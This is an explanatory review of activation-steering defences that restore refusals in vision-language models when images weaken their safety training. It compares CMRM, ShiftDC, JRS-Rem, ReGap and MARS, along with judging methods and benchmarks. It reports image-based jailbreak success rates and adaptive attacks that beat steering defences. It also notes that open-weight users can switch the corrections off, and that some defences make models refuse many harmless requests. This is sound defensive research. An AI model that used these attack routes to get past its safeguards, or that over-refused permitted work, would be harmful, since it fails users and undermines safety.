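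The team attributes the models' weakness to images moving activations to a region where text-based safety training doesn't apply. As evidence, they trained probes on text to recognise unsafe instructions, and nearly all of the probes fell to chance on image inputs. The steering vector contrasts two replies to the same kind of input, so it should encourage refusal even if images caused no shift. SARSteer, the speech method, similarly builds its vector from a refusal sentence.

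Another variant, VLM-Guard, takes its direction from the aligned backbone. It removes the component of the VLM's activations along that direction, then moves harmful requests towards refusal. In the example, the removal moves the activation from $(1.5, 3)$ to $(0, 3)$, further below the threshold. Any refusal therefore has to come from the second step, which depends on telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

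### Letting the model's recovery set the strength

A correction of fixed size can't widen the gap between harmful and harmless inputs that an image has brought close together. Suppose harmful requests with pictures project to 6.5 on the refusal axis and harmless ones to 6, with the boundary at 7. Adding 2.5 to both gives 9 and 8.5, so the model refuses both. Adding 2.5 to the harmful requests and 0.5 to the harmless ones gives 9 and 6.5, so the model refuses only the harmful ones, but it is difficult to know which inputs need the larger correction.

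Guo and colleagues' method, ReGap, adapts the drift correction to each input based on how the model responds to correction. After they counteracted the estimated drift, the model recovered some of its ability to recognise and refuse harmful inputs as processing continued. They call this recovery self-rectification and treat its strength as a signal of the model's estimate of how harmful an input is. Yang and colleagues use the name ReGap for an unrelated training penalty.

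Unlike OmniSteer, ReGap requires no training. Guo and colleagues report that it made models significantly safer on several multimodal benchmarks without reducing their general capabilities.

The approach relies on the model recognising harm once the drift is smaller. If a model can't connect a dangerous object in a picture with a harmless-sounding question, the recovery signal will probably stay weak, and so will the correction. Recovery also doesn't necessarily show that drift had hidden existing differences. Later layers respond nonlinearly, so moving activations closer to the refusal boundary might make those differences more visible anyway.

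### Why restored refusal does not identify the cause

Zou and colleagues based their correction on the idea that the model misjudges the harm, while Wei and colleagues thought it recognises the harm but fails to refuse. In the example, both corrections make the same change, moving $(1.5, 3)$ to $(4, 3)$, so the result can't be used to favour one explanation over the other.

A higher harmfulness projection after the correction doesn't show that the correction restored a lost signal either. With the earlier harmfulness direction of $(0.6, 0.8)$, the image version projects to 3.3 before the correction and to $0.6 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 3 = 4.8$ after it. The projection rises only because the correction's direction overlaps with the harmfulness direction. The text request projects to 3.2, slightly below the image version's 3.3 before the correction, so the model had lost no harmfulness signal.

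A more selective correction would leave harmfulness unchanged. The push of $(2.5, 0)$ has a component of 1.5 along the harmfulness direction. Removing that component leaves

$$(2.5, 0) - 1.5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, -1.2)$$

and adding this to $(1.5, 3)$ gives $(3.1, 1.8)$. The refusal coordinate is above the threshold, and the harmfulness projection is still 3.3. If a correction of this kind restored refusal in a real model, it would show that refusal can return without any increase in measured harmfulness, as Wei and colleagues would expect. If refusal returned only when the harmfulness projection also rose, the result would fit Zou and colleagues' account better.

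Qwen3-VL-8B can be used for a different test, because a blank image makes it refuse more harmless borderline requests. If the image moves activations towards refusal, a method that undoes this effect should make the model refuse less. CMRM should do so, because its vector would point towards compliance. JRS-Rem should do nothing, because the movement along its direction would be negative. If either method made the model refuse more of these requests, it would be adding caution rather than removing the image's effect.

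## How well steering holds up in controlled comparisons

The CMRM, ShiftDC and JRS-Rem papers test their methods on different requests and score the replies differently, so their published figures can't be used to tell which correction works best. Yin and colleagues compared simplified versions of CMRM and ShiftDC under equal conditions, and Wei and colleagues ran all three methods on the same requests. Steering restored refusals in both studies, but the gain depended heavily on the model, the layer and the scoring.

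### Pushes of equal size

Yin and colleagues subtracted one direction at one layer. For a request with activation $x$, let $\Delta$ be the change that a harmless image causes in that activation, and let $\hat{u}$ be the direction under test, scaled to length one. The intervention is

$$x' = x - \lVert \Delta \rVert\, \hat{u}$$

The team tested four kinds of direction: the average shift from harmless images; a text-only direction from refusal to compliance ("CMRM-like"); the average shift from attack images minus the average shift from harmless ones ("ShiftDC-like"); and random directions. For a given request, they pushed the activations the same distance along each direction, so any difference in the results comes from the direction itself. They also tested a written instruction to ignore the image. The tests covered five VLMs at three layers each, with 47 to 65 requests per combination of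 model and layer, all of which the models had refused as text.

LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 15.9% of the requests when they came with attack images. Subtracting the average image direction at layer 16 raised this to 61.9%, while subtracting a random direction left it at 15.9%. A general disturbance of the network therefore can't explain the gain.

The image direction clearly beat the random one in 13 of the 15 combinations, or 11 after correction for multiple tests. The other four were all at the earliest layer tested in their model. In every model the gain grew with depth, from 6–29 percentage points at the early layer to 54–79 at the late one.

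The push does more than undo the image's effect. At layer 16, the shift caused by a harmless image has an average cosine of 0.68 with the image direction, so subtracting the shift's full length along that direction removes about 1.5 times what the image added there. The overshoot is larger for directions less aligned with the shift. The test therefore shows that pushing along a direction can produce refusals, but not that cancelling the image's contribution is enough.

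The gain also depends on the steering strength. In a test on 40 requests, LLaVA's refusal rate was 10.0% without steering, 32.5% at the standard strength and 72.5% at twice that strength. The rate was still rising above the standard strength, although Yin and colleagues describe that strength as lying on a plateau. A different strength might also change the ranking of the directions.

Their results for the same model and layer also differ between two runs. Steering raised refusal to 61.9% in the main test but only to 34.9% in the run that compared all the candidates. The team attributes the difference to the second run including requests used to compute the direction, but that overlap would normally improve the results. Across all 15 combinations, the average gain was 41 points in the main test and 22 in the second run.

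### Different winners in different models

The table gives the percentage-point gain in refusals in the second run, averaged over each model's three layers. The last column is for the more emphatic of two instructions to ignore the image.

| Model | Image direction | CMRM-like | ShiftDC-like | Emphatic instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20 | 6 | 30 | 8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 13 | 14 | 28 | 9 |
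| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16 | 10 | 9 | 32 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 13 | 19 | 44 | 27 |
| Pixtral-12B | 47 | 36 | 18 | 57 |
| Average | 22 | 17 | 26 | 27 |

The ShiftDC-like direction produced the largest gain in both LLaVA models and Qwen2-VL-2B, and the instruction produced the largest gain in the other two models. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the plain wording gained 35 points, slightly more than the emphatic wording, but it had almost no effect in Pixtral and slightly lowered refusals in LLaVA. An emphatic instruction may simply make some models more cautious, since in LLaVA it moved activations further from their text-only position.

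Wang and colleagues found several equally effective directions in some text models. If VLMs are similar, the direction that performs best could vary from model to model without being the only refusal direction in any of them.

Yin and colleagues also measured accuracy on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. They counted how often each candidate was on the Pareto front, meaning that no other candidate beat it on refusal gain or accuracy without doing worse on the other. The instruction was on the front in nine combinations, the image direction and the ShiftDC-like direction in seven each, and the CMRM-like direction in two. Random directions restored no refusals but were also on the front in two, because Pixtral's accuracy happened to be a point or two higher with them. The team estimates measurement noise at about two points, so small differences in these counts mean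 little.

None of the directions reduced accuracy much, and the image direction's average effect on accuracy was within the noise in every model family. However, the image direction and the CMRM-like direction have identical accuracies in all 30 comparisons. This is hard to explain because their cosine similarity is never above 0.65, so one set of figures may be wrong.

The audit's versions also differ from the published methods. CMRM uses a blank image, so it is closer to the audit's image direction than to the audit's "CMRM-like" direction. The ShiftDC-like version uses neither ShiftDC's text direction nor its captions. The audit steers one layer at a time, while Liu and colleagues found that CMRM worked best when it changed every layer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, CMRM's unsafe rate was 4.32% when it changed all 32 layers and 16.94% when it changed only layers 5 to 24. The audit is therefore a good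 test of how much the direction matters, but a poor basis for ranking the published methods.

### One model's direction does not work in another

LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B have activation vectors of the same length, so a direction from one model can be applied to the other. Yin and colleagues swapped the two models' image directions at three depths, using 20 requests each time. At layer 20, Pixtral refused 15% of requests without steering, 75% with its own direction and 10% with LLaVA's. Pixtral's direction left LLaVA's refusal rate unchanged at 40% at every depth, though LLaVA's own direction raised it by only 5 to 15 points.

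The failure doesn't rule out a common mechanism, but developers have to compute the direction again for each model. This takes only 50 to 97 requests with harmless images and a few minutes on one graphics processor.

Within a single model, directions transfer much better. Wei and colleagues computed the JRS-Rem direction for LLaVA-1.5-7B separately from each of three datasets. On HADES requests with pictures and printed keywords, ASR was 12.4% with the direction from HADES and 13.2% and 13.6% with the directions from the other two datasets.

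### How the judge changes the gain

Yin and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases at the start of the reply. When they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judge the replies instead, the average gain fell from 41 points to 8. Refusals by this measure still rose in 14 of the 15 combinations and exceeded the random control in 13.

The gain is smaller mainly because the judge found a high rate of refusal even before steering. Without steering, it found refusals in 81% to 95% of replies to requests with attack images, while the phrase list found them in 11% to 32%. The judge counted polite deflections and indirect refusals that contain no stock phrase. The two methods gave the same label to only 43% of replies.

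If the judge is right, the images had mostly changed how the models declined, so there were few lost refusals for steering to restore. If the judge is too generous, it may have counted confused or evasive answers as refusals. Neither method measures whether a reply contains harmful help, so the audit can't show how many harmful answers steering prevented.

Wei and colleagues reduce this dependence by combining a phrase list with two safety classifiers. They count an attack as successful only if at least two of the three label the reply harmful.

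### The published methods on the same requests

The comparison includes two defences that do not change activations. AdaShield adds a defensive prompt, and ECSO, from *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, replaces the picture with a caption. The first three result columns give ASR in percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B on openly harmful requests with generated pictures. The last three give scores on ordinary questions, where higher is better.

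| Defence | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K | MM-Vet | ScienceQA | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 80.6 | 39.3 | 32.1 | 64.0 | 1754.9 |
| AdaShield | 28.4 | 32.6 | 23.8 | 27.3 | 39.5 | 1292.3 |
| ECSO | 30.0 | 17.0 | 22.2 | 30.1 | 57.8 | 1505.9 |
| ShiftDC | 67.2 | 44.3 | 33.0 | 30.0 | 64.1 | 1573.0 |
| CMRM | 73.8 | 49.2 | 46.2 | 15.3 | 45.2 | 679.8 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.2 | 12.6 | 19.0 | 31.6 | 64.0 | 1754.9 |

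JRS-Rem, the team's own method, has the lowest ASR on all three datasets and barely reduces performance on ordinary questions. It also uses more information than CMRM, because its direction comes from examples that the team had labelled as refused or answered. On HADES, a defensive prompt and a caption each did far better than ShiftDC and CMRM, although the prompt cut the ScienceQA score by more than a third.

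The MME results suggest that CMRM seriously damaged the models. MME has 14 subtasks made up of paired yes-or-no questions, with one question in each pair whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no. Each subtask is worth up to 200 points, 100 for the share of questions answered correctly and 100 for the share of pairs with both answers right. A model that always answered "yes" would score 50 per subtask, or 700 overall, and random guessing would average 1,050. With CMRM, the three models scored 679.8, 701.5 and 639.7.

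This damage may also make the safety results look better than they are. CMRM cut ShareGPT4V-7B's attack success rate from 73.1% to 12.3% on MM-SafetyBench images that combine pictures with printed keywords, but the same steered model scored 701.5 on MME. Some attacks may have failed because the replies no longer made sense.

### Why the original figures look better

CMRM did much better in Liu and colleagues' own tests, where it cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate to 3.15% on VLSafe. VLSafe's photographs are harmless, so subtracting the effect of a blank image should remove most of the problem. The HADES pictures show the harmful subject, but even there Li, Guo and colleagues found that a blank image raised ASR about two thirds as much as a harmful picture did. If CMRM had cancelled that part of the rise, ASR should have fallen by much more than 3.5 points.

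The type of picture can't explain the loss of usefulness either, because both teams tested ScienceQA. The score fell from 68.03 to 66.14 in the original paper and from 64.0 to 45.2 in the later comparison, although both used the version of CMRM that computes a separate vector for each input. The implementations probably differ. The original paper adds the text-minus-blank vector in one formula and subtracts it in another, and subtracting it would push activations further from text. Wei and colleagues describe CMRM as a subtraction, but we can't tell from their description which sign they used.

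The results for ShiftDC agree better than they first appear to. Zou and colleagues reported that it cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's ASR on MM-SafetyBench from 70.5% to 43.6% when the images combined pictures with printed words. On the most similar test, where the text is harmless without the picture, Wei and colleagues measured a drop from 67.2% to 38.3%. The disappointing result is on HADES, which was not one of the main tests in the ShiftDC paper.

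ShiftDC copies its refusal coordinate from a caption, so ECSO, which uses the caption itself, gives a rough estimate of how well ShiftDC could do. On HADES, ECSO cut ASR by 47.3 points, while ShiftDC cut it by 10.1. In this model, the caption must therefore also restore refusal through something other than that coordinate. ShiftDC's direction might have suited HADES poorly because Wei and colleagues computed it from harmful requests in MM-SafetyBench. But JRS-Rem worked well on HADES with a direction from MM-SafetyBench, so a different source of requests doesn't always make a direction fail.

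The teams' results also differ for methods that neither team designed. AdaShield lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's MME score by about 9 points in Zou and colleagues' tests and by 463 in Wei and colleagues' tests. Differences in the prompts or in how the software reads answers must account for some of that gap, and they could affect ShiftDC's and CMRM's scores too. Each team's comparison favours its own method, so a test by researchers with no method of their own would be more convincing.

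### Refusing harmless requests

Neither comparison directly measured over-refusal, which general benchmarks can miss. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) cites a more suitable test, MOSSBench, which measures refusals of harmless multimodal requests.

Steering towards refusal also makes text models refuse harmless requests. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* found that this effect varied by model family and was largest in Llama models. In tests for *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, SASA, a defence that trains a classifier on activations, raised Gemma 3's refusal of unsafe pictures from 18.2% to 90.0%, but it also made the model refuse 71.1% of safe ones.

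Steering only some inputs can limit the harm to ordinary performance. Removing JRS-Rem's threshold made it steer more inputs, which lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's ASR on HADES only from 12.4% to 11.4% but cut its ScienceQA score from 64.0 to 59.3. Yin and colleagues tried steering only when the image's shift was longer than the median for their calibration requests, and the gain in refusals hardly changed. Because those requests came with harmless images, about half of ordinary inputs would still exceed the median.

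### Access to activations and attackers who adapt

All of these corrections require access to activations while the model runs. A company can apply them to its own models, and anyone can apply them to an open-weight model, but a customer who can only send requests to a hosted model can't. Outside researchers also can't check whether the same directions exist in hosted models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. In open-weight models, a user who wants harmful answers can switch the correction off.

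An attacker can adapt to a steering defence even without access to the activations. Yin and colleagues assumed that attackers would not adapt. In *SteerProbe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested such adaptive attackers against three steering defences, including CMRM, on three models, including Qwen3-VL-8B. The average rate of harmful answers rose from 7.43% to 18.36%.

Wei and colleagues tested JRS-Rem on 100 HADES requests against an attack designed with full knowledge of the defence. The attack succeeded on at most 14% of the requests, compared with 12% for an attack designed without that knowledge and 79% with no defence. This is encouraging, but the designers of a defence may not think of the attack that works best against it.

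### Newer models

Most of the evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5 and other models in which images badly weaken refusal. Wei and colleagues also tested JRS-Rem on three generations of Qwen, using openly harmful requests accompanied by pictures combined with printed keywords. The table gives ASR and ScienceQA accuracy, in percent, before and after steering.

| Model | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K | ScienceQA |
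|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 14.9 → 2.8 | 20.6 → 3.7 | 20.5 → 1.5 | 80.4 → 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.1 → 2.0 | 17.4 → 4.3 | 13.8 → 2.3 | 83.8 → 83.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.4 → 0.9 | 6.0 → 2.9 | 7.0 → 3.1 | 86.8 → 85.3 |

On the same HADES inputs, LLaVA-1.5-7B started at 84.9% and Qwen3-VL-8B at 2.4%. Steering therefore had little room to improve Qwen3-VL-8B, and it lowered that model's ScienceQA score by 1.5 points. The team didn't run ShiftDC or CMRM on the Qwen models, so JRS-Rem's lead over those two methods may not hold there.

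Steering can help more when only the picture is harmful. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions* compares MARS, its own method, with AdaSteer, an earlier steering method for text models. On HADES attacks, a safety classifier judged 92.0% of Qwen3-VL 8B's replies safe without steering, 98.5% with AdaSteer and 99.6% with MARS. When the model had to caption unsafe pictures, AdaSteer raised refusals by 4.4 points and MARS by 64.3.

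In Qwen3.5 9B, however, AdaSteer did less damage than MARS. MARS cut the model's accuracy on MMMU from 50.8% to 38.2%, while AdaSteer raised it slightly to 52.0%. MARS had also reduced the model's accuracy on MMMU-Pro. Models that reason before answering may need different methods, since *Beyond a Single Direction* reports that a written chain of thought disrupts simple steering of refusal.
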